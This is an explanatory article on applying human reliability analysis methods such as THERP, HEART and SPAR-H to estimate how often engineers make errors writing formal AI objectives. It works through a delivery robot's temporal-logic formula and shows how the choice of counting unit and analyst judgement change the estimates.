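# Using human reliability analysis to estimate errors in writing formal AI objectives

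## What is human reliability analysis, and what counts as an error in a written objective?

Human reliability analysis (HRA) is a family of methods for predicting human error. An analyst takes a defined task, works out what the people doing it could get wrong, and estimates how likely each error is. The result is usually a human error probability (HEP), such as a 0.003 chance that an operator skips a step in a procedure. Engineers developed these methods for weapons assembly and nuclear power, and other industries later adopted them.

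People can also make errors when writing an objective for an AI system. A formal objective is a machine-readable statement of what the system should achieve or avoid. It may be a formula in temporal logic (a notation for what must hold over time), a reward function (a rule that scores the system's behaviour with a number) or an executable test (a program that checks whether a result is acceptable). If the objective is wrong, a system that follows it perfectly will still do the wrong thing. HRA seems a natural way to estimate how often people write wrong objectives, but it requires agreement on what counts as an error. That agreement is harder to reach for writing an objective than for operating a valve.

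### Why engineers wanted a number

Human reliability analysis began at Sandia, a contractor that worked on US nuclear weapons. Nobody could field-test the finished weapons, so Sandia had to predict their reliability, and the predictions had to account for errors by assembly workers. Rook (1962), in *Reduction of Human Error in Industrial Production*, examined about 23,000 production defects and attributed 82 percent of them directly to human error.

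Rook ranked assembly errors by both how often they occurred and how likely they were to make a unit fail. Holes in the solder occurred at about 7 joints in 100, but Rook put the chance that such a hole would cause a failure at 1 in 10,000. Solder splashes were seventy times rarer but headed the list, because Rook gave each one an 8 percent chance of causing a failure. Rook acknowledged that these failure chances were largely estimates. Adding up the risks, Rook calculated that without inspection or testing, about 16 percent of the units of one electronic component would fail from assembly errors alone, and that a few simple changes to the procedure would reduce this to about 7 percent. Rook offered the case mainly as an illustration, but it shows how the probabilities could be used to rank errors and decide whether a fix was worth its cost.

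Nuclear plants gave engineers a second reason to estimate human error. A probabilistic risk assessment breaks an accident down into events, gives each event a probability and combines the probabilities. Engineers can take the failure rate of a pump from equipment data. If an operator has to start the pump, they also need the probability that the operator will fail to do so. Simon French, of Manchester Business School, describes the early methods as treating people like any other component that could fail.

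Kelly and Boring (2009) work through a small case in *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a training course for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Operators must isolate one reactor cooling system from another. They fail if they do not restore signal power (0.01), do not restore control power (0.01), or leave both of two valves open (0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005). These three probabilities add up to 0.025. The total cannot be calculated if any of the human error probabilities is missing.

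The Sandia psychologist Alan Swain was largely responsible for extending human reliability analysis from weapons to reactors. *Fifty Years of THERP and Human Reliability Analysis* (Boring, 2012) recounts how he presented the first formal method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), at a symposium in 1962. Swain had adapted it to nuclear power by 1975, when the US government published its Reactor Safety Study. After the Three Mile Island meltdown of 1979, the NRC made a refined version a central part of plant safety. Swain and Guttmann (1980) drafted the *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, and the final version followed in 1983.

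Oil companies, air-traffic controllers and car makers followed, and by 2009 reviewers could list 39 distinct methods. The American Petroleum Institute (API, 2001) issued a guide for managers in the process industries that includes a sample THERP problem. The NRC has since built a newer framework, described in *The General Methodology of An Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS-G)* (Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, 2021).

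Human reliability analysis has never had enough data to support its methods. Swain told Boring that he was disappointed by the failure to collect more hard data on human tasks, and that he had never meant his tables to be "written in stone". The data collected for the NRC's newer framework still include expert judgement, alongside simulator records and experiments.

### Errors over opportunities

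The definition of an HEP is a simple fraction:

HEP = number of errors observed ÷ number of opportunities for that error

Kishani and Asadi (2018), in *Modeling Impact of Human Errors on the Data Unavailability and Data Loss of Storage Systems*, apply human reliability analysis to a case where both the opportunities for error and the errors themselves are clear. Each time a technician replaces a failed disk in an array, there is one opportunity for error. The error is pulling out a working disk instead of the failed one, and nobody would dispute that it is an error, because the whole array goes down. Kishani and Asadi put human error probabilities (HEPs) across several industries at between 0.001 and 0.1. Kelly and Boring give 0.001 to 0.01 for average performance.

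An error rate depends on what the analyst counts. Rook estimated that assemblers transposed two wires at a rate of 0.0006, based on 13,083 observations, or about eight transpositions. The observations included only pairs of wires that could be transposed. The sample component had 22 such pairs, so the same error has a probability of about 0.013 per component, more than twenty times the rate per pair.

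Small rates also need checking. Rook gives a rate of 0.00003 for leaving out a component, based on 10,388 observations. A single omission in that sample would give a rate of about 0.0001, three times higher, so the published figure cannot be simply the number of omissions divided by the number of observations. Rook labelled the rates "predicted", and this one must have involved some adjustment or judgement.

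Error rates depend on the conditions in which they are measured. Swain (1963), in *A Method for Performing a Human-Factors Reliability Analysis*, warned that error rates in working conditions were often at least a hundred times lower than in university experiments, partly because psychologists design experiments to produce plenty of errors. In one data bank that Sandia used, experimental rates were multiplied by about 0.008 to allow for this. Error rates from classroom exercises may also need such a correction.

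Swain counts an action as an error only if it could make the system less likely to meet some criterion of success, so the first step of THERP is to define the failure. Rook's examples of failure range from a component outside its acceptance specification to a weapon that detonates prematurely. A blob of solder that counts as an error when failure means missing the specification may be irrelevant when failure means premature detonation.

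### A delivery robot

Consider a robot that carries parcels around a building. Its operator wants two things. The robot must not recharge between picking up a parcel and delivering it, and it must not enter the lab while the lab door is closed. An engineer might write:

G(pickup → (¬recharge U deliver)) ∧ G(closed → ¬lab)

The words stand for propositions, each true or false at any given moment: *pickup* is true when the robot picks up a parcel, *lab* when it enters the lab, and so on. The arrow means "if … then", ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". The two capital letters are temporal operators:

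- G, "always": G *p* is true if *p* holds now and at every later moment.
- U, "until": *p* U *q* is true if *q* holds now or at some later moment, and *p* holds at every moment before that.

The first clause means that whenever the robot picks up a parcel, it does not recharge until it delivers. The second means that the robot never enters the lab with the door closed. Excluding brackets, the formula has 2 clauses and 13 symbols (8 operators and 5 propositions).

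In an invented example, 100 engineers write this formula and ten of them get exactly one symbol wrong. The HEP is 0.10 per formula, 0.05 per clause and about 0.008 per symbol. Depending on the unit, an analyst could report the same results as "an error rate below one percent" or "one formula in ten is wrong".

Formulas with the same meaning can have different numbers of symbols. An engineer can put both clauses under a single G, which keeps the meaning and gives a formula with 12 symbols. Replacing *closed → ¬lab* with *¬(closed ∧ lab)* also keeps the meaning. A grader who compared these answers with the original symbol by symbol would find errors where there are none. The sensible test is whether two formulas are true of exactly the same behaviours, so the formula or the clause is a better unit than the symbol.

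### Wrong translation or wrong requirement

Suppose the engineer writes F ("eventually") where the second clause needs G. The clause becomes F(closed → ¬lab). F *p* is true if *p* holds now or at some later moment, and an "if … then" statement is true whenever its first half is false or its second half is true. A single moment when the door is open or the robot is not entering the lab therefore satisfies the clause. A robot that starts in a corridor has already satisfied it, and can then enter the closed lab any number of times without violating it.

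This is a translation error because the formula and the author's plain-language requirement mean different things. Someone who has both can find the error by comparing them.

If the engineer translates both clauses perfectly but nobody thought to require that the robot keep clear of people, the omission is a requirement error. Comparing the formula with the sentence will never reveal it, because the sentence omits the requirement too.

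Translation errors and forgotten requirements need separate estimates, since only translation errors have an obvious denominator. The operator's two sentences give two opportunities for a translation error, or one if the unit is the whole formula. The opportunities to forget a requirement would be all the things the operator should have thought of, and nobody has a list of those. An analyst can still ask what fraction of objectives lack something important, but the numerator depends on how hard and how long somebody looked for omissions.

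Some cases fall between the two. The "until" in the first clause is true only if the delivery eventually happens. A robot that picks up a parcel, never recharges and never delivers it violates the formula, yet it has arguably obeyed the instruction not to recharge between pickup and delivery. A grader who has only the English sentence cannot tell whether the formula is wrong or the operator left out something obvious. Here the operator does want every parcel delivered, so the formula is right, but nobody could mark it until that was settled. The meaning of *lab* has to be settled too. If it meant "is in the lab" instead of "enters the lab", a robot inside the room when the door closed would break the rule without moving.

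### Kinds of error, and what makes them likelier

HRA sorts errors in several ways, most of which also apply to formulas. An omission leaves out something required, such as the lab clause, while a commission does something wrongly, such as writing F for G.

Some omissions are specific to formal notations. Spichkova (2014), in *Human Factors of Formal Methods*, points to specifications in which the writer must state that during some intervals the component produces no output and its variables stay unchanged. If the writer leaves this out, perhaps because it seems too obvious, the component's behaviour in those intervals is undefined.

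The psychologist James Reason's scheme, which Kelly and Boring teach alongside omission and commission, classifies errors by the person's intention. In a slip, the person has the right idea but does the wrong thing, like an engineer who means G and types F. In a lapse, the person has the right idea but forgets to act on it. In a mistake, the idea itself is wrong, as when the engineer believes that F(closed → ¬lab) keeps the robot out of the lab. The slip and the mistake here produce the same formula, but an engineer who rereads it may well notice the slip, whereas one who made the mistake will check the formula against the same false belief and approve it.

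The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen also distinguished actions by how much thought they take. Skill-based behaviour involves little or no conscious control. Rule-based behaviour applies a familiar rule or procedure to a familiar situation. Knowledge-based behaviour occurs when the situation is new and the person has to reason it out.

Writing the robot's formula can involve all three levels. Typing the symbols is skill-based for anyone who does it daily. The lab clause fits a stock pattern ("always, if this, then not that"), so writing it is rule-based for an experienced engineer. Deciding what should happen to a parcel that the robot cannot deliver takes knowledge-based reasoning, and so does noticing that nobody has mentioned people. A beginner may have to reason out every symbol. The level therefore depends on both the person and the task, and an analyst cannot determine it from the formula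 alone.

Circumstances, called performance shaping factors in HRA, then raise or lower the probability of error. They can be internal to the person, such as skill and attitude, or external, such as noise or the layout of the equipment. Boring found that the number of factors considered ranges from one to fifty, depending on the method. The length of a label is a simple external factor. In the data that Swain used, a two-digit label added 0.0002 to the chance of error, and a label of six or seven digits added 0.0009.

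External factors may well matter more than internal ones. Swain's rule of thumb was that poor equipment design could raise error rates tenfold or more, while poor training and motivation ordinarily raised them no more than fivefold. Rook took a similar view of assembly work. If the same held for writing formulas, clearer notation would prevent more errors than another logic course. But the rule comes from weapons work, and it may not transfer to a task where a person must understand what "until" means before any notation can help. Spichkova called the human factors of formal methods "almost unexplored" and complained that the methods' designers cared more about soundness and mathematical beauty than about whether an average engineer could read the result. Experimenters have since begun to measure how often people get such formulas wrong.

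The original tables mostly cover familiar work. The chapters of Swain and Guttmann's draft cover reading displays, operating controls, setting valves and following written procedures. The task closest to writing an objective is preparing written procedures, which has a short table. The chapter on data sources comments briefly on errors of judgement.

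## How does THERP produce an error probability, and what does it give for a written objective?

In the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), an analyst breaks a job into steps, looks up a human error probability (HEP) for each step, adjusts it for the circumstances, and combines the results into an error probability for the whole job. *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants* (Bell and Swain, 1983) divides this work into twelve stages, from a first visit to the plant to a final meeting with the engineers who model the equipment.

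The human error probabilities (HEPs) come from the tables in Chapter 20 of Swain and Guttmann's Handbook. The values below are from its 1980 draft. More than thirty years later, *P-203* (Boring and Gertman, 2016), a training course for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, still taught THERP, with its own lesson, an exercise and about fifty pages of tables.

### Breaking the job into steps

Bell and Swain expect the analyst to question an operator until the analyst could do the job, or at least follow every move. The analyst then writes a task analysis, which lists each action and the ways it could go wrong. Bell and Swain define a task as activity that the operator sees as a unit, or that must be done as a whole to reach some part of the system's goal. This definition depends partly on how the operator sees the work, so two analysts who talk to different operators could divide the same job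 differently.

Analysts usually choose not to list actions that the procedure doesn't call for. Where an operator might turn the wrong switch, they estimate the chance of a wrong choice but don't usually predict which switch the operator will turn instead. This is a drawback for formulas, because the effect of a wrong symbol depends heavily on which symbol it is. Writing F instead of G in the delivery robot's lab clause almost cancels the rule, while some other changes don't change the meaning.

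The analyst next draws an event tree. Each possible error is a fork with one branch for success and one for failure, and each branch has a probability. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of that sequence of events. If any single error would make the task fail, only one path leads to success.

Swain and Guttmann draw some of their trees for hypothetical calibration jobs, and a small invented one shows the arithmetic. A technician has to recalibrate three amplifiers, using the same test set-up for all of them. Suppose the HEP for the set-up is 0.002 and the HEP for adjusting each amplifier is 0.001. All four steps have to go right, so:

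P(failure) = 1 − (0.998 × 0.999³) ≈ 0.005

Adding the four HEPs gives almost the same answer, 0.002 + 3 × 0.001 = 0.005, because the chance of two errors in one job is tiny. The multiplication assumes that each HEP still holds after the earlier steps have gone right. If one step affects the next, the analyst can adjust the HEPs with THERP's dependence equations.

### Choosing and adjusting the numbers

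The analyst gets the probabilities for the tree by finding a table entry that matches each step. The value in the table is the nominal HEP. If no entry matches exactly, Bell and Swain let the analyst use the value for a similar task or extrapolate from it. What the person does must be similar in both tasks, but the equipment can be quite different. Bell and Swain add that judging this similarity takes someone trained in human performance.

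When the tables contain no close enough match, *Quantifying Human Error Probability (HEP)*, a guide to the same calculation, suggests using historical data, advice from experienced analysts, simulations of the activity and earlier risk assessments. It also requires the analyst to record where each value came from, which seems especially important for a task as unlike control-room work as writing logic.

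Nominal HEPs apply to fairly good conditions. The plant is running normally, nobody is wearing protective clothing, and the light and noise are tolerable. The staff are qualified and have been in their jobs for at least six months. Administrative control is about average for the industry. Bell and Swain admit that deciding whether a real plant fits this description is "highly subjective" and that no absolute guidelines exist.

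If the conditions differ, the analyst adjusts the HEPs. Swain and Guttmann provide multipliers for stress and skill:

| Stress | Experienced, step-by-step work | Novice, step-by-step work | Experienced, dynamic work | Novice, dynamic work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | ×2 | ×2 | not applicable | not applicable |
| Optimum | ×1 | ×1 | ×1 | ×2 |
| Moderately high | ×2 | ×4 | ×5 | ×10 |
| Extremely high | HEP = 0.25 | HEP = 0.25 | HEP = 0.25 | HEP = 0.25 |

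A novice is anyone with less than six months in the job. Dynamic work involves interacting with a changing system and includes decision-making. Under extreme stress, everyone gets an HEP of 0.25, with bounds of 0.03 and 0.75, regardless of the nominal value.

Swain and Guttmann based these multipliers on their own judgement, and they call estimates for anything other than optimum stress "highly speculative". They had some evidence that experienced people do better than novices under high stress, but they ignored the difference to avoid underestimating errors.

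Many other performance shaping factors have no multiplier. For example, if a plant's labels are very poor, Bell and Swain advise moving the HEP towards its upper bound, and the analyst decides how far. Swain and Guttmann expect most users to settle for rating a plant's administration as "good", "average" or "poor" and then decide subjectively what difference it makes.

The analyst also has to allow for recovery, meaning that somebody notices and corrects the error before it does harm. In Swain and Guttmann's example, a driver has a 0.01 chance of trying to insert the car key upside down, so someone who starts the car three times a day will do it about once a month. The driver always corrects the error, so it has no consequences, but the HEP is still 0.01. Bell and Swain often leave recovery until late in the analysis, because if a sequence's probability of failure is already too low to matter,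 the analyst can drop it without analyzing recovery.

Finally, the analyst sets uncertainty bounds for each HEP, usually by dividing and multiplying it by an error factor. Swain and Guttmann's general guideline is a factor of ten for HEPs below 0.001 and three for those between 0.001 and 0.01. For HEPs above 0.01, they divide by five to get the lower bound and multiply by two to five to get the upper. According to Bell and Swain, the bounds roughly cover the 5th to the 95th percentile of the HEPs expected for an action across all possible scenarios. They warn that the bounds come from subjective judgement and are not statistical confidence limits.

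For a routine step-by-step job like recalibrating the amplifiers, the guidelines allow a factor of three to five. Dividing and multiplying 0.005 by five gives a range of 0.001 to 0.025. Some of the technicians may be novices, and the Handbook's chapter on skill assigns novices twice the HEP of experienced technicians, although its table does not apply this doubling to step-by-step work at optimum stress. Doubling the upper bound to be safe widens the range to 0.001 to 0.05, so the technician's chance of failure could be anywhere from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 20.

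### Where the table values came from

Swain and Guttmann ranked their sources by how closely the work resembled work in a nuclear plant. Nuclear plants came first, followed by plant simulators, process industries such as refineries, and comparable jobs in other industries and the military. Field studies and experiments with real tasks came next, and university experiments with artificial tasks came last. Generally, the less similar the work was, the more data was available.

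Hardly anyone had recorded HEPs in nuclear plants. American plants reported errors only when they led to a reportable event, so the reports missed errors that somebody caught in time. The reports also didn't count the opportunities for error. One research group divided the number of errors reported over 25 months by the number of months the plants had been operating. The result, in errors per plant per month, shows which errors are common but cannot serve as an HEP.

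The entry for reading a meter shows how a measured error rate could become a table value. In one study, people reading two-digit numbers from dials got at least one digit wrong 5 percent of the time. In another, British naval petty officers read power meters aloud, and readings within one unit in the last digit counted as correct. From 30 inches away, they made 60 errors in 2,520 readings, a rate of 0.024.

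The Handbook's HEP for reading such a meter is 0.003, an eighth of the petty officers' rate. Swain and Guttmann justified the lower figure by arguing that a plant meter is usually accurate only to about 3 percent of its scale, so an error in the last digit seldom matters. They had no experimental data on how often people make gross errors, which do matter. Their allowance is reasonable for meters, but it would be hard to justify for formulas, where writing "eventually" instead of "always" substantially changes the meaning.

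Expert judgement affects most of the tables to some degree. Applying an error rate from one task to another means judging how alike the tasks are. Swain and Guttmann often had no relevant hard data and relied on judgement, guided by data from the most similar tasks they could find. They usually consulted two or three people informally rather than a formal panel of up to ten judges with standard forms and statistical scaling, because the informal judges knew the task better and were easier to get hold of.

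Bell and Swain likewise describe most of the HEPs as extrapolations from work outside nuclear plants, and they tell analysts to use better data if they can find it. For many years before the Handbook, weapons analysts gave almost every individual action an HEP of 0.01 because they had nothing more specific.

Some of the tables look like order-of-magnitude estimates. The HEP for forgetting a spoken instruction is 0.001 with one item to remember, 0.003 with two, 0.01 with three, 0.03 with four and 0.1 with five. Each value is about three times the one before. Swain and Guttmann rounded these from more detailed figures, and the pattern is plausible, but the difference between 0.003 and 0.004 doesn't mean much.

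### The table for written procedures

The table on preparing written procedures gives an HEP of 0.003, with bounds of 0.001 and 0.01, both for omitting an item and for writing one incorrectly. Swain and Guttmann apply these figures to formal procedures, informal lists, maintenance tags and lists of valves to restore, so an item is something like one valve on a list or one step in a procedure. The writers are typically engineers or other highly qualified technical staff. Swain and Guttmann complain that engineers write for other engineers, so typical plant procedures do not suit the people who use them.

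Swain and Guttmann based their estimates for written procedures partly on plant visits and two studies of plant procedures. They call 0.003 one of their "standard estimates" for errors of omission and commission. The same HEP, with the same bounds, appears for misreading a meter, choosing the wrong control from a group of identical ones, and skipping a step in a short procedure with no boxes to tick. It is probably best understood as a default for routine slips, and it is weak evidence of how often people make errors in writing.

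The table also excludes some of the most serious problems with written procedures. Swain and Guttmann describe an operator in a simulated accident who ran back and forth for several minutes looking for a critical switch because the procedure gave the wrong four-digit number for it. They also cite an evaluation at Three Mile Island, where investigators judged only 7 of the 15 procedures relevant to the accident to be adequate. One emergency procedure had no instructions for what to do if the high-pressure injection system had started automatically.

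Swain and Guttmann saw no way to quantify inadequacies like these, which they attributed to a failure to test the procedures and to anticipate the situations in which people would need them. Their error probability of 0.003 for omissions covers only an item that the writer intended to include, and they had no way to determine what else the writer should have included.

For a formal objective, the table can therefore cover translation errors at most. It applies if the engineer accidentally leaves out the lab clause, but it gives no probability for missing a requirement that nobody thought of. Swain and Guttmann were also unable to estimate the probability of errors in changing an existing procedure, so the table doesn't cover an engineer who revises the formula after a trial run.

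It is also unclear whether the 0.003 already accounts for review. Swain and Guttmann say elsewhere that their HEPs give the chance of making an error before anyone corrects it. But they apply the figures for written procedures to documents that "reach the working crew for use on the job", and somebody may have checked those documents by then. An analyst who lowers 0.003 to allow for review may therefore be counting the same review twice.

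Whether the table applies to translation errors depends on Bell and Swain's test of similar behaviour. Copying a valve number onto a list and turning "do not recharge before delivery" into a temporal formula are both writing tasks, but they require different thinking. Bell and Swain note that most of the tabled HEPs are for rule-based actions, and that there is relatively little information on errors of interpretation and decision-making. The lab clause may qualify as rule-based for an experienced engineer who has written many like it. The clause with "until" is more doubtful, because the writer has to work out what happens if the delivery never comes.

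The Handbook's entry for simple arithmetic might suit a formula better. Its HEP is 0.01, more than three times the HEP for writing an item incorrectly. Writing a clause is arguably as similar to doing a sum as to filling in a tag, and THERP has no rule for choosing between the two entries.

### One formula, several answers

Suppose the analyst accepts the table for written procedures. The engineer can omit an item or write it incorrectly, so the two HEPs of 0.003 add up to about 0.006 per item. This is an illustrative figure, since the Handbook has no HEP for writing temporal logic. For a formula with *n* items, and assuming that errors in different items are independent, the calculation is the same as for the amplifiers:

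P(at least one error) = 1 − (1 − 0.006)ⁿ

The robot's formula has 2 clauses and 13 symbols, so *n* could be 1, 2 or 13. The table below also shows the bounds for each *n*. The two lower bounds add up to 0.002 per item, and the two upper bounds add up to 0.02 per item. The last column applies the multiplier of ten for a novice doing dynamic work under moderately high stress, such as a new engineer facing a deadline.

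| What counts as an item | Number of items | Estimate | Bounds | Novice under stress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole formula | 1 | 0.6% | 0.2% to 2% | 6% |
| Each clause | 2 | 1.2% | 0.4% to 4% | 12% |
| Each symbol | 13 | 7.5% | 2.6% to 23% | 55% |

Changing the unit from the whole formula to the symbol raises the estimate about twelvefold, even though the engineer, the formula and the HEP per item stay the same. The bounds don't overlap, since the highest value for the whole formula is 2 percent and the lowest for the symbols is 2.6 percent. Swain and Guttmann meant their bounds to cover differences in people and conditions and their own uncertainty about the true HEP, but not uncertainty about what counts as an item, because that is obvious in a list of valves.

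The clause is probably the best match because each clause expresses one of the operator's two sentences, much as a line in a procedure expresses one instruction. On this reading, the estimate is 1.2 percent, or 2 percent if the analyst uses the HEP for arithmetic instead.

Symbols are almost certainly too small a unit for assigning error probabilities. When an operator writes down a number of more than three digits, the Handbook assigns one HEP of 0.001 to the whole number, not one to each digit. Counting symbols also makes the estimate depend on how the formula is written. The equivalent formula with a single G has 12 symbols, which lowers the estimate from 7.5 to 7.0 percent.

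Counting symbols may still be reasonable when the writer is a beginner, because Bell and Swain define a task partly by what the person doing it sees as a unit. A beginner who has to reason out each symbol may see 13 units where an expert sees two. But this choice of unit already allows for inexperience, so an analyst who also applies the novice multiplier counts inexperience twice. The 55 percent in the table includes this double counting.

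Bell and Swain recommend a bounding analysis over a strictly quantitative one when the information behind an estimate is weak. A bounding analysis estimates how good or bad the result could be. For the robot's formula, the bounds for a single clause-based estimate would be 0.4 and 4 percent, and they would be wider if the analyst is unsure about the writer's skill or stress level.

Swain and Guttmann claimed only that their HEPs should be adequate for comparing equipment, procedures and practices within a plant, and for rough comparisons between plants. Comparisons are less sensitive to the unit, as long as the analyst uses the same one throughout. The table has the same HEP for every kind of writing, so if an analyst compared two ways of writing the robot's objective, such as a temporal formula and an executable test, any difference would have to come from the number of items or from the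 analyst's own view of which is harder.

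## What do methods that cover unfamiliar tasks and judgement give for the same objective?

THERP's estimate for the delivery robot's formula, counted by clause, was 1.2 percent, but it rests on tables that mostly cover rule-based work. Several later methods were meant to cover unfamiliar tasks and the thinking behind an action.

David Gertman and colleagues at Idaho National Laboratory published an early method, INTENT, in 1992. It covers decision errors, which correspond to mistakes in Reason's scheme. Writing F in the belief that it keeps the robot out of the lab is one example. Nobody had counted such errors, so experts supplied upper and lower probabilities for each error on a list. The analyst rates the circumstances to place an estimate between the two. The list describes errors by plant crews, so using INTENT for logic would require new expert judgements.

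HEART, SPAR-H, CREAM and IDHEAS-ECA are easier to try on the robot's formula. The comparison assumes that the same engineer writes it each time. She has written temporal formulas most weeks for a year, nearly all from standard patterns, and has rarely used "until". She works in a quiet office with no deadline, and her company has no written procedure for the task. Each method gets two codings, which differ only in how an analyst describes her work.

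### HEART: a task type and its error-producing conditions

Jeremy Williams proposed the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART) in 1985. The analyst picks one of nine generic task types, each with a nominal HEP, and then decides which of 38 error-producing conditions are present. These conditions are HEART's version of performance shaping factors, and each has a maximum multiplier for the HEP. *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles* (Bell and Williams, 2016) lists maximum multipliers of about 17 for unfamiliarity with a task, 11 for time pressure and 1.4 for boredom.

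A condition is rarely present at full strength, so the analyst also estimates what proportion of its effect applies, from 0 to 1. With M for each maximum multiplier and P for each proportion, the formula is:

HEP = nominal HEP × [(M₁ − 1) × P₁ + 1] × [(M₂ − 1) × P₂ + 1] × …

If the answer comes out above 1, the analyst uses 1.

In a commonly taught example, a plant operator has to isolate a bypass route, a task with a nominal HEP of 0.003. The operator is inexperienced (multiplier 3, proportion 0.4), has to use a technique opposite to the usual one (multiplier 6, proportion 1) and misjudges the risk (multiplier 4, proportion 0.8). Adjusting each multiplier for its proportion gives factors of 1.8, 6 and 3.4, so the HEP is 0.003 × 1.8 × 6 × 3.4 ≈ 0.11, about 37 times the nominal value.

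Bell and Williams later checked the task types against thirty years of published experiments. They took one error rate from each suitable experiment and averaged the rates on a logarithmic scale. The results appear in their chapter of *Advances in Human Error, Reliability, Resilience, and Performance*, edited by Boring. Four of the types could conceivably describe writing a formula:

| Type | Kind of task | 1985 value | Revised value | Revised bounds | Experiments |
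|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | Complex, needing a high level of comprehension and skill | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.05 to 0.6 | 37 |
| D | Fairly simple, done quickly or with little attention | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.02 to 0.19 | 54 |
| E | Routine, highly practised and quick, needing little skill | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.005 to 0.09 | 46 |
| F | Changing a system's state by following procedures, with some checking | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.00002 to 0.04 | 6 |

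The values for C and E barely changed, and they are now based on far more data, with about 440,000 experimental trials for type C alone. The value for type F is much less certain, since its upper bound is 2,000 times its lower bound. Type F also describes somebody operating a system, so it is a poor match for the robot's formula.

Two things weaken this agreement as evidence. Bell and Williams sorted the experiments into task types themselves, so the result depends partly on how they read the descriptions. Much of the evidence also comes from laboratories, and Swain warned that error rates are higher there than at work. A value of 0.17 may therefore be too high for an engineer doing her ordinary job.

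In the first coding, the analyst chooses type E with no error-producing conditions because the engineer writes formulas every week. The HEP is 0.02.

For the second, the analyst notes that she has to understand two requirements and express them in logic, and chooses type C. Since she has seldom used "until", the analyst adds unfamiliarity at a tenth of its full effect:

0.17 × [(17 − 1) × 0.1 + 1] = 0.17 × 2.6 ≈ 0.44

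Most of the difference comes from the task type, which raises the estimate by a factor of 8.5. The proportion matters nearly as much. If the analyst sets it at 0.3 instead of 0.1, the HEP becomes 0.17 × 5.8 ≈ 0.99, and the engineer is almost certain to get the formula wrong. HEART provides no way to measure whether somebody is 10 or 30 percent unfamiliar with "until". The analyst also risks double counting, because the need for comprehension that puts the job in type C may be what makes "until" unfamiliar.

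HEART doesn't specify whether the task is the whole formula or a single clause either. The calculation above treats the whole formula as one task. If each clause is a separate task, type E gives an error probability of 1 − 0.98² ≈ 0.04, and type C, without the unfamiliarity, gives 1 − 0.83² ≈ 0.31.

Bell and Williams did a similar review of the error-producing conditions. They looked for experiments with at least ten people per condition, participants who resembled the working population, and results reported as errors, not reaction times. About 180 papers qualified. They kept 32 of the 38 multipliers, raised the other six and added two new conditions. The 32 include multipliers for which nobody had published anything to challenge the original value. For example, Bell and Williams say that researchers have not systematically studied the conflict between short-term and long-term objectives,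 but they kept its multiplier.

Two of the changes are relevant to formulas. The multiplier for displays and procedures with inconsistent meanings rose from 1.2 to 3, based on a few studies, one of which found 2.2 times as many errors. A specification in which *lab* sometimes means "enters the lab" and sometimes "is in the lab" has a similar fault. Distraction is a new factor, with a maximum multiplier of 4. Bell and Williams found this surprisingly low, as one might expect an interruption to have a far larger effect.

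### How the process industries use generic values

Chemical plants, refineries and offshore platforms use HEART because it is quick and doesn't depend on nuclear equipment. Bell and Williams cite an analysis of whether control-room operators would fail to complete a corrective task in time to prevent a hazardous event. They also cite uses outside the process industries, such as data entry for radiotherapy, where a person turns a prescription into machine settings. Radiotherapy data entry is a little closer to writing an objective, because the machine will carry out a wrong setting as entered.

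Some process engineers use even coarser values. In layer of protection analysis, a simplified risk assessment that counts the safeguards between a fault and an accident, an operator's response to an alarm is commonly given a failure probability of 0.1. An engineer can assign this value in minutes. But it is a convention for a trained person with a clear alarm and enough time, so it isn't a basis for estimating errors in writing a formula.

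Many sites don't calculate a probability. They pick out the tasks where an error could lead to a major accident, work out where each is vulnerable and improve the conditions. HEART suits this approach because its user manual links the error-producing conditions to remedies. An analyst who can't defend either 0.02 or 0.44 for the robot's formula can still see that somebody should define *lab* and give the engineer practice with "until".

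Other industries have kept HEART's arithmetic and replaced its task types. The British human-factors specialist Barry Kirwan developed one version for nuclear plants and another for air-traffic control, with task types taken from controllers' work. Somebody could adapt HEART to formal specification in the same way, but would first have to measure error rates for its typical tasks.

### SPAR-H: thinking and doing

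Idaho National Laboratory developed SPAR-H (Standardized Plant Analysis Risk–Human Reliability Analysis) for the NRC, whose analysts use it to judge how serious an event at a plant was. It has only two base rates, 0.01 for "diagnosis" and 0.001 for "action". Whaley, Kelly and colleagues (2011) explain in *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* that diagnosis means any kind of thinking, from interpreting a confusing situation to simply deciding to act. The action rate comes from simple movements such as pressing a button or turning a dial.

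Almost every task includes some thinking, so the analyst normally calculates both the diagnosis and action parts and needs a reason to leave one out. In writing the robot's formula, typing the symbols is action and everything else is diagnosis.

The analyst then rates eight performance shaping factors: available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, ergonomics, fitness for duty, and work processes. Each has several levels, and each level has a multiplier. The ones most relevant to writing a formula are:

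| Factor | Level | Diagnosis | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedures | Not available | ×50 | ×50 |
| Procedures | Incomplete | ×20 | ×20 |
| Procedures | Available, but poor | ×5 | ×5 |
| Experience | Low (under about six months) | ×10 | ×3 |
| Complexity | High | ×5 | ×5 |
| Complexity | Moderate | ×2 | ×2 |
| Time | Expansive | ×0.01 | ×0.01 |

Anything nominal has a multiplier of 1. Boring and Blackman traced the origins of the multipliers, most of which go back to THERP.

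With D for the adjusted HEP for diagnosis and A for the one for action, the chance that at least one part goes wrong is:

HEP = D + A − (D × A)

The robot's engineer has more than six months' experience and no deadline, so those factors are nominal. The difficulty is the missing procedure. Whaley and colleagues tell analysts to choose "not available" only if the lack of a procedure materially affects the chance of error. If it doesn't, they should rate procedures as nominal even though none exist. Two analysts can therefore agree that the company has no procedure and still code it differently:

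- Procedures nominal: 0.01 + 0.001 − 0.00001 ≈ 0.011
- Procedures not available: (0.01 × 50) + (0.001 × 50) − (0.5 × 0.05) = 0.5 + 0.05 − 0.025 = 0.525

One judgement has raised the estimate from about 1 in 90 to slightly more than 1 in 2.

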